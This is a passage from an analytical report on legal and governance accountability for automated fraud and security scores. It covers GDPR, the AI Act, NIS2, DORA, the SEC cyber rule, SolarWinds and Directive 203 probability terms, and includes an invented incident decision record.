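| Decision | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud score freezes a customer's account | Probably apply if the freeze is automatic and has serious effects | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |
| A detector flags an employee as an insider threat | Apply if the score largely determines a serious decision | Probably apply from December 2, 2027 | Probably applies, in practice from the same date |
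| A detector isolates a server | Don't apply | Probably don't apply | Doesn't apply |

### An account frozen by a fraud score

If software freezes an account without human involvement and the customer can't pay the rent, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies. A single declined card payment is less likely to have a significant enough effect. Where Article 22 applies, the bank needs an exception. The GDPR's introductory text lists fraud monitoring and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorize automated decisions, but the bank still has to point to a law that does this and includes safeguards. Without one, the bank could argue that automatic freezes are necessary for its contract with the customer, who would then have the right to have a person review the freeze.

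The customer has a right to an explanation even when an exception makes the freeze lawful. The vendor's role determines who must provide it. A vendor that decides for itself how to combine data from many banks resembles SCHUFA and may have to answer the customer directly. If the vendor only processes data on the bank's instructions, the bank must answer. The GDPR then requires the vendor to help the bank as far as possible, but the vendor may not be able to help much if it can't explain its own model.

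A good explanation could also help criminals. If a bank tells a customer that the payment would have gone through from their usual phone, a thief who receives the message learns to steal the phone as well. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment concerned trade secrets and other people's data, so it doesn't settle how much a bank must reveal about its defenses. The GDPR allows national laws to limit access to prevent crime, and money-laundering rules can forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them. Any such limit has to come from the law, so a bank can't impose one just because it prefers secrecy.

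The AI Act adds little here. Its category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't apply. A bank that also used the fraud score to decide who gets a loan could not rely on that exclusion.

### An employee flagged as an insider threat

An alert that only prompts an analyst to look at an employee's activity probably doesn't affect the employee enough for Article 22 to apply, but a suspension or dismissal does. The employer will usually say that a manager made that decision, which is a good answer if the manager interviewed the employee and examined the evidence, but a poor one if the manager suspends nearly everyone the system flags. The SCHUFA reasoning might then apply, though the case for it is weaker when the employer runs the detector itself, because no second company is withholding the information.

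Article 86 of the AI Act would often be more useful to the employee. It applies even when a person made the final decision, as long as that person relied on the output of a high-risk system. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behavior, which seems to describe a detector that scores each employee's day. A vendor could reply that its product is meant to protect data, not to evaluate workers. A court might accept this argument for a tool that monitors files and happens to record user names, but the argument would be weaker for a tool that gives every employee a risk score.

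The explanation might also reveal something the employer had not noticed. For example, Angdembay found that an employee's profile influenced the score in the detectors he audited. An employer that left out this influence would not be describing how the system reached its score.

### A server isolated by a detector

When a detector disconnects a company's payment server, thousands of customers may be unable to buy anything. None of them can demand an explanation under Article 15 or 22, because the decision was about a machine. An employee might be able to demand one if the software disconnects their laptop because of how they behave, which is closer to the insider case.

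The AI Act treats some systems in critical infrastructure as high-risk, but only if they are safety components, such as a water pressure monitor. According to the Act's introductory text, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A shop's payment server isn't critical infrastructure in any case.

The exclusion is less certain for a water company, because people could be harmed if its detector wrongly isolates the server that controls the pumps. The Parliament and Council added a paragraph in 2026 that counts AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The paragraph makes no exception for cybersecurity, and introductory text can't override an article. However, it qualifies a rule about systems used for convenience and efficiency, and its stated aim was to narrow the category, so the exclusion probably survives.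 If it doesn't, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to the detector, but Article 86 would not, because it leaves out critical infrastructure.

In all three examples, the AI Act requires the organization using AI to take measures to support its staff's understanding of it. The 2026 changes weakened this duty, and employers no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Teaching analysts what each kind of score means would be a reasonable first step.

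### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The European Commission's original version would have made automated decisions easier to justify. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could call automation necessary simply because it had designed its service that way. A bank with no staff to review frozen accounts could then cite that lack of staff as its justification. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a group that campaigns against the proposal.

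The Council, which represents the EU's member states, appears to have dropped this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that it was missing from an early compromise text. The Council agreed its position on October 21, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarizes the GDPR amendments in that position without mentioning Article 22, which suggests that the article would stay as it is. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expects negotiations to continue into 2027. The current Article 22 applies until they end.

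Another amendment could matter more for security tools, whose logs consist largely of user names, device numbers and internet addresses. The Paypers reports critics' view that such identifiers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin describes a narrower change, under which the same data could be personal for a company that can identify the people but not for an independent recipient that can't. On that reading, an employer would still have to answer its employees, but an independent vendor that scored only coded identities might not. This could reopen part of the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed.

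### What managers must understand

Two other EU laws place duties on the people who run an organization. One is NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive that covers mainly medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Under Article 20, managers must approve their organization's measures against cyber risk and oversee how it carries them out. They can be held liable if the organization breaks the rules on those measures. They must also train to identify risks and judge how the organization handles them. Each EU country implements the directive through its own law, so the details of liability differ.

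The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Article 5 gives the management body ultimate responsibility for risks from information technology. Its members must keep their knowledge current enough to understand and assess those risks. Buying a detector from a vendor doesn't transfer this responsibility. US directors also have oversight duties, mainly under company law.

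Neither article requires a director to explain an individual score. The right to an explanation entitles a person to an account of one decision that has already affected them, while the duty to understand a risk applies before anything goes wrong and covers how a system behaves across many decisions. An organization can therefore meet either obligation and still fail the other.

Suppose a bank freezes 1,000 accounts a month because of their fraud scores, and 900 of them belong to customers whose payments were genuine. The bank could send each customer an accurate letter that meets the standard in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but its directors still wouldn't understand the risk unless they knew that nine in ten freezes were mistakes.

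Before letting a detector disconnect the payment server, the directors could ask how often the detector raises false alarms, what an hour without payments would cost, and who can reconnect the server at night. If they had good answers and set sensible limits, they could defend the arrangement to a supervisor after a false alarm, even if nobody could explain why one file had scored 0.97.

An authority or court may decide that a vendor's trade secrets limit what a customer can learn about a score, but neither Article 20 of NIS2 nor Article 5 of DORA gives managers a similar exception. If a vendor won't disclose its false alarm rate, managers still have to judge the risk of relying on its product.

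## What directors are shown and what they must be able to answer

Directors are more likely to see a security rating than the score a detector gave to a file, which rarely reaches them. A security rating is a single grade that an outside firm gives to the whole company or to one of its suppliers. The rating firm Bitsight uses a scale from 250 to 900, while its competitor SecurityScorecard gives letters from A to F. Insurers use ratings to judge applicants, and companies use them to check suppliers they have no time to inspect. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2025), a paper from ISS-Corporate, which sells ratings, calls such scores "decision-ready metrics".

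### How a firm rates a company from outside

A rating firm doesn't need the company's permission or help. It typically works as follows:

1. It works out which internet addresses and domain names belong to the company.
2. It examines them from outside for problems such as expired certificates, outdated software and services that should not be open to the internet.
3. It checks whether the addresses appear on lists of computers that send spam or spread malware, and whether criminals are offering the company's data.
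4. It grades the company in each category, then weights and combines the grades.

Mistakes in the first step affect everything that follows. If an address now belongs to a business the company sold last year, that business's infected computers will lower the company's rating. Scanning from outside also can't show what happens inside the company, including whether staff will act on an alert. When thieves stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, its security products raised alerts, but its security team didn't act on them.

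### Whether ratings agree and predict breaches

Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared four firms' reports on the University at Albany. They had invited ten firms, but only these four provided a report for free. FICO, Bitsight and RiskRecon all judged the university high risk and near the bottom of the education sector, but ComplyScore gave it a high score.

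ComplyScore relies heavily on questionnaires and compliance with standards, so it was partly measuring something different from the other three firms. Those three agreed fairly well overall, but less well on the details. Bitsight marked the university down for out-of-date certificates, while RiskRecon gave the university's web encryption 8.6 out of 10, above the sector's average. Bitsight thought infections highly likely, while ComplyScore gave 100 out of 100 for a year without any. A director who asked what to fix first would have received different answers from different firms. Keskin and colleagues advise companies to get more than one rating, though a study of one university can't show how often ratings diverge.

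They also didn't test whether a low rating predicts a breach. Yang Liu and colleagues tried this in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), using 258 measurements that anyone could make from outside an organization. Their model identified 90% of the organizations that later reported an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Some of the researchers founded a company that FICO later bought.

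Those results are impressive, but the base rate matters too. Suppose a company has 1,000 suppliers, of which 20 will suffer a breach in the coming year. A model this good would flag 18 of the 20, along with 98 of the other 980. About one flagged supplier in six would have a breach, nearly eight times the rate among suppliers in general. The rating is therefore a good reason to review those 116 suppliers first, but not enough to justify dropping one without a review.

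Bitsight and SecurityScorecard have each published work with the insurance broker Marsh McLennan that links lower ratings to more security incidents. Both firms sell the ratings, so they have an interest in that result.

### The right to dispute a rating

In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings*, which it had drawn up with rating firms and companies they rated. The principles are voluntary, and the most important one gives a rated company the right to challenge its rating and submit corrections. The rating firm should have an appeals process and mark a challenged rating as disputed until it settles the challenge.

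The principles also give a company access to its own rating and the data behind it, so that it can see what it is disputing. Under other principles, rating firms should publish evidence of how well their models have performed, give notice before they change a method, and keep a company's rating independent of whether it is a customer.

The company that sold a business last year could therefore have the old address removed and ask for a new rating. But it would have little hope of using the process to argue that expired certificates deserve less weight, since the weights are the rating firm's judgment. It also has no reason to report errors in its favor. A rating that has been through a dispute is more likely to be fair to the company, but it may still not give customers a reliable warning.

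### The SEC's 2023 rule

Investors receive a different kind of account. In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule requiring public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. The rule also requires them to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

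The legal test of materiality comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or would see it as significantly changing the total mix of available information. The test has no fixed dollar threshold, and harm to a company's reputation or customer relations can make an incident material even if the immediate cost is small. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and the size of its consequences.

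The company must file within four business days of determining that the incident is material, and it must make that determination "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects, including likely ones. If some of this is still unknown, the company says so and files an amendment later. The US Attorney General can postpone a filing that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

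A provision called Item 106 requires companies to describe each year their processes for managing material cyber risks, management's role, and the board's oversight, including how directors learn about these risks. The SEC also proposed making companies disclose which directors were cybersecurity experts, but dropped the idea.

### A breach rated "low, 96% confidence"

Suppose a listed company runs dental clinics. On Monday, its security software reports that someone has used a stolen password to enter the patient records system, and rates the breach "low, 96% confidence".

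The 96% could be the software's confidence that an intruder got in or its confidence that the breach is minor. If the vendor confirms the second meaning, and the company's own records show that the software is well calibrated, about one in 25 breaches labeled "low" with this score will be more serious than that. The score doesn't show how much more serious, and magnitude is one of the two factors in the *Basic v. Levinson* test.

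The vendor also decides what "low" means. If the software grades a breach by how many computers the intruder reached, a breach of a single server will score low even if that server holds every patient's medical history. A reasonable investor would care more about the medical histories than about the number of computers.

The software's data may also be incomplete. In this example, the database log shows that the intruder opened 41 patient files, but two hours of the log are missing. On Wednesday an analyst checks the network records and finds that the server sent out enough data that night to contain 400,000 files.

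The same password had appeared in two other "low" alerts the week before. The SEC's definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", so the three alerts could together be one material incident. The software scored each alert separately, so a person has to notice the connection.

The following Tuesday, the CISO, the finance chief and the company's lawyers determine that the breach is material. The company must file by the Monday after that, and almost nothing in the filing can come from the original score.

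Suppose an employee closes the alert on Monday because of its label, and the files turn up for sale two months later. The four-day period never began, because nobody determined that the breach was material. But the SEC could ask why the company took two months to assess a breach it had discovered on the first day.

A company can't assemble its lawyers for every minor alert, and 24 out of 25 of these labels would be right. A more practical safeguard is to decide in advance which systems matter to investors and have a person examine every breach of them, whatever its score. Canale's simulated company did something similar when it kept the riskiest alerts away from the language model.

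### SolarWinds and R.R. Donnelley

The SEC has tried, with mixed results, to hold companies accountable for how they sorted security alerts. In June 2024, the printing company R.R. Donnelley agreed to pay about $2.1 million to settle one such case. Its intrusion detection alerts went first to an outside security provider, which passed some to Donnelley's staff. In late 2021 the provider passed on several alerts about the same malware, but the staff, relying partly on the provider, left infected computers connected for more than three weeks. Intruders took data belonging to 29 clients. The SEC said Donnelley had no adequate procedure for getting such alerts to the people who decide on disclosure. Donnelley settled without admitting or denying this, so no court tested the argument.

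A court tested a similar argument against SolarWinds, a software supplier whose product Russian intelligence had used to reach thousands of its customers. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. One claim concerned suspicious activity involving the product that two customers, including Palo Alto Networks, had reported in 2020. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds scored both incidents too low under its own response plan, so they never reached the executives who would have considered disclosure.

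Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed that claim and most of the others in July 2024. He reasoned that people can make mistakes within a sound system, and that the SEC had not shown that this one was badly designed. He also rejected the SEC's argument that rules on accounting controls cover cybersecurity, an argument it had used in the Donnelley settlement a month earlier. But he let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on SolarWinds' website had misled investors about passwords and access controls. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, and it can't bring those claims again.

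Under this reasoning, one misgraded incident is unlikely to make a company liable. A company can rely less on the ruling if it knows its grades are often wrong and keeps using them to decide what executives see, because that is closer to a fault in the system. The SEC sued Brown, the head of security, and none of the directors, so a head of security may face questions before the directors do.

### The directors' duty of oversight

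Shareholders can sue directors under state company law, and many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware's standard comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, and the state's Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* ten years later. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. In both cases, the shareholders must show bad faith, so an honest mistake isn't enough, even if it was careless.

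SolarWinds' shareholders tried to meet this standard and failed. They complained that the full board had received no report on cybersecurity in the two years before the attack became public. In 2022 a Delaware judge called the reporting poor, but found no bad faith. The board had made committees responsible for overseeing cybersecurity, one of them had received a briefing, and the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

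Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, or from experts the company chose with reasonable care. A director who accepts the CISO's assessment that a breach is minor is probably protected. It is less clear whether a director who accepts a number directly from software is too, since the law refers to relying on people.

This legal duty is much weaker than the one in the first premise of the accountability argument, which requires an answerable person to give reasons for each decision. A board could meet the Delaware standard without asking how a score was produced. NIS2 and DORA give European managers more explicit duties to understand cyber risk. In the United States, the pressure on directors to give reasons comes mostly from investors, customers, insurers and the press rather than from the threat of personal liability.

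### The campaign to rescind the SEC rule

Five US financial trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish the requirement to report incidents on Form 8-K. One of the five was SIFMA, which represents securities firms. They repeated the request in April 2026, in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), and also asked the SEC to abolish the annual account. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that they were still pressing their case in June.

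The associations mainly object that a company may have to announce an attack while it is still going on. The announcement can alert other criminals. It also commits the company to statements about facts that may soon change, and investors can sue over those statements. Extortionists have also threatened to report victims to the SEC. The associations would prefer confidential reports to the government, which a forthcoming rule would require. Companies in critical sectors would have to tell CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about a substantial incident within 72 hours. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*.

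The associations' evidence that the SEC's rule has failed is less convincing. SIFMA points out that filings under the new item fell by more than half in 2025, while companies made about 50 cyber-related filings under an older, optional item after May 2024. The associations conclude that companies don't need the new item. But in May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to stop using the new item for immaterial incidents, so they may have switched because of that request.

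Investors also wouldn't learn anything from confidential reports. The associations answer that older rules would still require companies to disclose material incidents, in their regular reports if not before. Investors could wait longer for those reports if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal to let companies replace three quarterly reports with one semiannual report. Stock exchanges also require companies to disclose material events promptly, but don't set a four-day limit.

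The SEC's cybersecurity rule appears to have still been in force in late November 2026, with no formal proposal to rescind it. The SEC's file on the petition, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*, lists only three letters from 2025, from a bank, a manufacturers' association and a group of consumer and privacy organizations. But the SEC is reviewing its disclosure requirements line by line, as A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes, and has proposed withdrawing its climate disclosure rule, so it could withdraw the cybersecurity rule too. The legal test of materiality would still apply, and directors would still need to know whether a breach met it.

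### What boards are advised to ask

Two widely used guides cover what directors should find out. The *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2023), from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and the Internet Security Alliance, recommends that boards treat cybersecurity as a risk to the whole business, make sure they have access to expertise, and discuss the risks in financial terms. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code for medium-sized and large organizations, recommends that boards agree who owns cyber risks, receive formal reports at least quarterly, and have the organization test its response plan at least once a year.

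Neither guide focuses on individual scores. The table turns their general advice into questions about the dental company's breach, with invented answers, and groups the questions by what would count as an answer.

| What the board needs | Question | An answer it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What do we know apart from the score? | The intruder opened 41 patient files. Network records show a transfer large enough for 400,000. |
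| Error record | How often has "low" been wrong? | Staff rechecked 100 breaches that the software had rated low. Four were serious. |
| Owner | Who decided, and who could have overruled them? | The head of incident response closed the alert. The CISO reopened it two days later. |
| Alternative considered | What else could explain this, and what else could we have done? | The employee might have logged in herself, but she was on a flight. We considered shutting down the records system, which would have closed the clinics for a day. |
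| Means of reversal | If we are wrong, how do we undo it? | We can reconnect the system in 20 minutes. We can amend a public filing, but we can't withdraw the news. |

The question about the owner has the most direct support in the UK code. The code's advice on response plans is relevant to the question about reversal, and the NACD's advice on financial exposure helps a board compare alternatives. The question about errors has the weakest support. The closest advice in the UK code is to agree on measures and track them, but a company could do that by counting blocked attacks every quarter without ever checking how many "low" ratings were wrong. A vendor's score also helps least with this question, because the error rate depends on the company's own network.

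A board can ask a rating firm the same questions. For a supplier with a poor rating, the evidence would be the list of problems the firm found, and the error record would be the share of similar suppliers that later had a breach. The owner would be whoever decides whether to keep the supplier.

### What boards do ask

There is much less evidence of what directors ask, because board meetings are private. Surveys mostly measure whether directors and security staff talk at all. Keri Pearlson and Lucia Milică surveyed 600 directors for *Boards Are Having the Wrong Conversations About Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that 47% served on boards that regularly interacted with their CISO. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* for 2025, 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, down from 38% in 2021. That survey includes many small firms, so the share is probably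 higher among the large companies the guides were written for.

The annual disclosures that the SEC requires should be a better source, but they describe how information reaches the board rather than what directors do with it. SIFMA says that companies' descriptions have become very similar, partly because they copy one another. It uses this to argue against the requirement, so it has a reason to exaggerate, but companies that fear lawsuits do have good reason to reuse others' wording.

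Lawsuits sometimes make board minutes available, as in the SolarWinds case, where shareholders complained that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity. Such cases are unrepresentative because people sue after something has gone wrong, but they suggest that some boards hear too little about cybersecurity to get as far as asking about a score. The five questions in the table remain advice because nobody appears to have tested whether boards that ask them make better decisions.

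## Writing a security judgment that a board can check

A board can check the reasons for a decision more easily if somebody wrote them down at the time. US intelligence agencies have rules for recording their reasons, because presidents and generals act on judgments they can't verify themselves. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out these rules in Directive 203, whose current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015). Congress required such standards in 2004, after the agencies failed to predict the September 11, 2001 attacks and wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

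### Likelihood and confidence in Directive 203

An analyst who describes how likely something is must use one of seven terms, or an approved synonym. Each has a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

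Confidence is separate from likelihood and expresses how well founded the judgment is, given the sources, the logic and the analyst's knowledge of the topic. If two analysts both put the chance of an intrusion at 35%, one because 14 of the last 40 similar alerts were real and the other on a hunch, the first can justify more confidence. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. When a security product reports an intrusion with "97% confidence", its users have to guess whether the figure is a likelihood or a confidence level.

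The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In a 2019 paper, researchers at the National Intelligence University complained that the directive never defined its confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria and confused both analysts and readers. They gave the nonsensical example of an analyst who judges that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has low confidence in that judgment. If the evidence is weak, the analyst has no grounds for near certainty. The same objection applies to a detector's score of 0.97 with little evidence behind it. The company should lower the probability to one that its evidence supports, rather than call an intrusion "almost certain, with low confidence."

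ODNI also sets rules for the reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts should describe their sources and anything that affects the sources' quality, such as age, gaps or possible deception. They should distinguish facts from assumptions, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and name signs that would change the judgment. They should also assess other plausible explanations, particularly when an unlikely event, such as an intrusion into a payment system, could do great harm.

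### How readers interpret the terms

In 1951, US analysts wrote that a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped found modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what they thought the phrase meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018, *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*).

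A published scale helps only if readers see it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats and measured how much the person's range overlapped with the official one.

Their measure penalized precise answers. The official range for "likely" is 55–80%, so someone who answered 60–75% scored only 60% overlap, even though the answer lies entirely within that range. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalyzed the data and counted such answers as full agreement.

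| Where readers could find the percentages | Average overlap, original measure | Average overlap, revised measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 51% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 60% |
| In a pop-up over the term | 40% | 60% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

On either measure, brackets worked far better than the alternatives. Only 47% of the people given the link opened the table, so a glossary at the back of a board report probably wouldn't help much. The participants were members of the public, mostly Australians, but few directors have training in the directive's terms either.

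"Unlikely" caused the most disagreement. When Wintle and colleagues asked about the word by itself, people's best estimates averaged 22%, although the official range extends to 45%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of earlier studies, reports that readers' estimates for "rare" in medical contexts averaged 10% but also varied widely.

Some practitioners consider the directive's scale too fine. One, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, reports in The Cipher Brief that very few of them used the scale, and doubts that anyone can forecast human behavior so precisely. The objection is weaker for security alerts, because a company can count how many past alerts were real. Wintle and colleagues also cite evidence that forecasters can distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than the directive's seven.

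### NIST's four principles

ODNI wrote its directive for human analysts. For software, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, propose four principles that apply to any AI system that is supposed to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output.
- Meaningful: the people who are meant to use the explanation can understand it.
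- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly describes how the system produced the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

A bare score of 0.97 does not meet the first principle, and for most directors a printout of the detector's file measurements would not meet the second. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, also called faithfulness, from the accuracy of the decision.

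"Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" illustrates knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the program should answer that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that instead of guessing the species. Similarly, a detector that its vendor tested only on office laptops should not score a payment server. The company can't rely on the detector to flag this, because detectors can remain highly confident after they stop being accurate. It would be safer for the vendor to list the systems on which it tested the detector.

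The principles are useful for questioning a score, but they don't cover how to act on it. A manager who has a full explanation of a 0.97 score still has to decide whether to shut down a server.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system or a course of action is acceptable. Engineers have long used them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The writer divides a claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly, and lists objections to them. Suppose a company wants to let its security staff shut down a payment server when a detector gives the server a high score. The main claim is that this rule will save more than it costs.

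| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Enough of these alerts are real | Results of the last 40 alerts | Most of them concerned laptops |
| A shutdown would prevent the loss | In an exercise, staff stopped a staged theft in 20 minutes | A real thief might copy the data before the alert |
| No cheaper action would do as well | A comparison of costs | Some of the costs are guesses |

The main claim is established only if all three sub-claims are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A director who finds every row convincing may therefore be too confident in the conclusion.

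An assurance case can take days to write, so it is best suited to a standing rule that the board approves in advance. For a single alert, staff need a shorter record that uses the same evidence.

### When a shutdown pays

Suppose the detector scores a payment server 0.97 for compromise, meaning that an intruder controls it. A shutdown would cost $600,000, and an unchecked intrusion would cost $4 million. If a shutdown averts the whole loss, it pays when the expected loss from leaving the server on is greater than the cost of shutting it down:

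p × $4,000,000 > $600,000, so p > 0.15

Here p is the probability of an intrusion. The company's analysts found that 35% of past alerts in this score band were real, so the best estimate of p is 0.35, not 0.97. The expected loss from leaving the server on is $1.4 million, and a shutdown saves $800,000 on average.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If a shutdown averted only half the loss, the threshold would double to 0.30. A third option can also change it. Suppose the company could block all of the server's connections except those to its card processor, which would cost $50,000 and avert half the loss. The expected cost of this option would be $50,000 + p × $2,000,000, so a shutdown would be the cheapest option only if p were above 0.275.

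A company may reasonably act below the threshold if an intrusion would also harm people whose losses aren't in the $4 million, such as customers who have to deal with stolen cards. It should then include that harm in the calculation or record it as a separate reason.

### An illustrative decision record

The record below is invented. It follows Directive 203 in keeping likelihood and confidence apart.

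| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | March 9, 02:40. We used evidence up to 02:30. |
| Claim | It is unlikely (about 35%) that an intruder controls payment server 3. |
| Confidence | Moderate. We have checked results from our own network, but only six of the past alerts concerned payment servers. |
| Evidence | A program that is not on our approved list started at 02:10. The change records show no planned work. The network log shows no unusual outgoing data. We have saved the queries and copies of the logs. |
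| What the score adds | The detector scored the server 0.97. The vendor doesn't say why. The detector may have reacted to the unapproved program, so we don't count the program and the score as two independent signs. We use the score to find comparable past alerts. |
| Track record | Of the last 40 alerts that scored 0.95 or higher, 14 (35%) were real. Analysts investigated all 40. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 50%. |
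| Main assumption | A shutdown will avert the whole loss of $4 million. If it averts less than about 90%, blocking most connections is cheaper. |
| Alternatives | Other explanation: a technician ran a maintenance tool without recording it. The technician on call has not answered. Other actions: leave the server on (expected cost $1.4 million) or block most connections ($750,000). |
| Decision | Shut down the server at 02:45 (cost $600,000). We will restart it if the technician accounts for the program and we confirm that the file is genuine. |
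| Owner | The head of incident response decided. The CISO can overrule the decision. |
| Review | March 9, 06:00: should the server stay off? April 8: was the alert real? Add the answer to the track record. |

The record lets the company justify this decision without knowing why the detector produced 0.97, and a director can dispute several of its claims. The weakest is the assumption that a shutdown would avert the whole loss, since an intruder might already have copied the card data slowly enough to avoid notice. The 35% estimate is also uncertain. At 22%, the lower end of the plausible range, blocking most connections would cost less than a shutdown.

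The number in brackets matters because shutting down a server over an "unlikely" intrusion may seem odd. A director who saw only the word might assume a probability of 22%, the average in Wintle and colleagues' study, and conclude that the staff had chosen the wrong option.

### The same alert with a 9% track record

Now suppose that only 9 of the last 100 alerts in the score band were real, which is plausible when the base rate is low. The score, the unapproved program and the costs are the same as before.

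| Action | Expected cost at 35% | Expected cost at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the server on | $1,400,000 | $360,000 |
| Block most connections | $750,000 | $230,000 |
| Shut down the server | $600,000 | $600,000 |

A shutdown now costs $240,000 more than doing nothing, and blocking most connections is the best choice. The claim in the record changes to "very unlikely (about 9%)", and the decision changes to blocking. This decision is also less sensitive to error in the estimate than the first, because with 100 past alerts the true rate is plausibly between 5% and 16%, and blocking is the cheapest option throughout that range.

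A manager who treated 0.97 as the probability of an intrusion would calculate an expected loss of $3.88 million and shut the server down in both cases.

### When there is no time to write

An intruder may need only minutes, but the head of incident response in the example spent half an hour on the evidence and the record. The company can avoid much of this delay by preparing a template for each important system. The template can already include the costs, the track record, the possible actions and the owner's name, since these don't depend on the night's events. Staff would then add only the evidence, any other explanation and the decision. If an action is cheap and easy to reverse, they could take it first and complete the record within the hour.

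Templates may also improve the reasoning, though the evidence is indirect. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts brief training in organizing and combining information. Afterwards, their probability judgments were more consistent with one another and with Bayes' theorem. Mandel compared the same people before and after the training, so practice might account for part of the improvement.

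Other structured methods have made judgments worse. In one popular with intelligence agencies, analysts list the evidence in rows and the possible explanations in columns, then mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Mandel and Tetlock point out that analysts interpret "consistent" in different ways. They also cite an experiment in which analysts who were trained in the method and used it made more logical errors in their probabilities than untrained colleagues. A company should therefore test its template on old alerts before relying on it. Entries that staff can count or look up, such as "14 of the last 40", leave less room for interpretation.

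### Records written after the fact

Someone who shut down a server on instinct could fill in the record the next morning and make the decision seem carefully reasoned. This needn't be dishonest. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts often can't give a valid reason even for a correct decision. If the form has a box for a reason, they may feel obliged to invent one.

A time-stamped log that nobody can alter would show which entries came before the shutdown. It would also prevent staff from changing 9% to 35% once they knew the outcome. But a time stamp can't show that the written reasons were the real ones, because an analyst can make up a reason before acting as easily as afterwards. Staff should be free to write "not known" or "acted on instinct" without being punished by managers, because admitting this is more useful to a board than inventing a reason.

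### Weak evidence in a tidy form

A well-organized record can make poor evidence look better than it is. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. Mandel and Tetlock similarly warn that structured methods may give analysts unjustified confidence.

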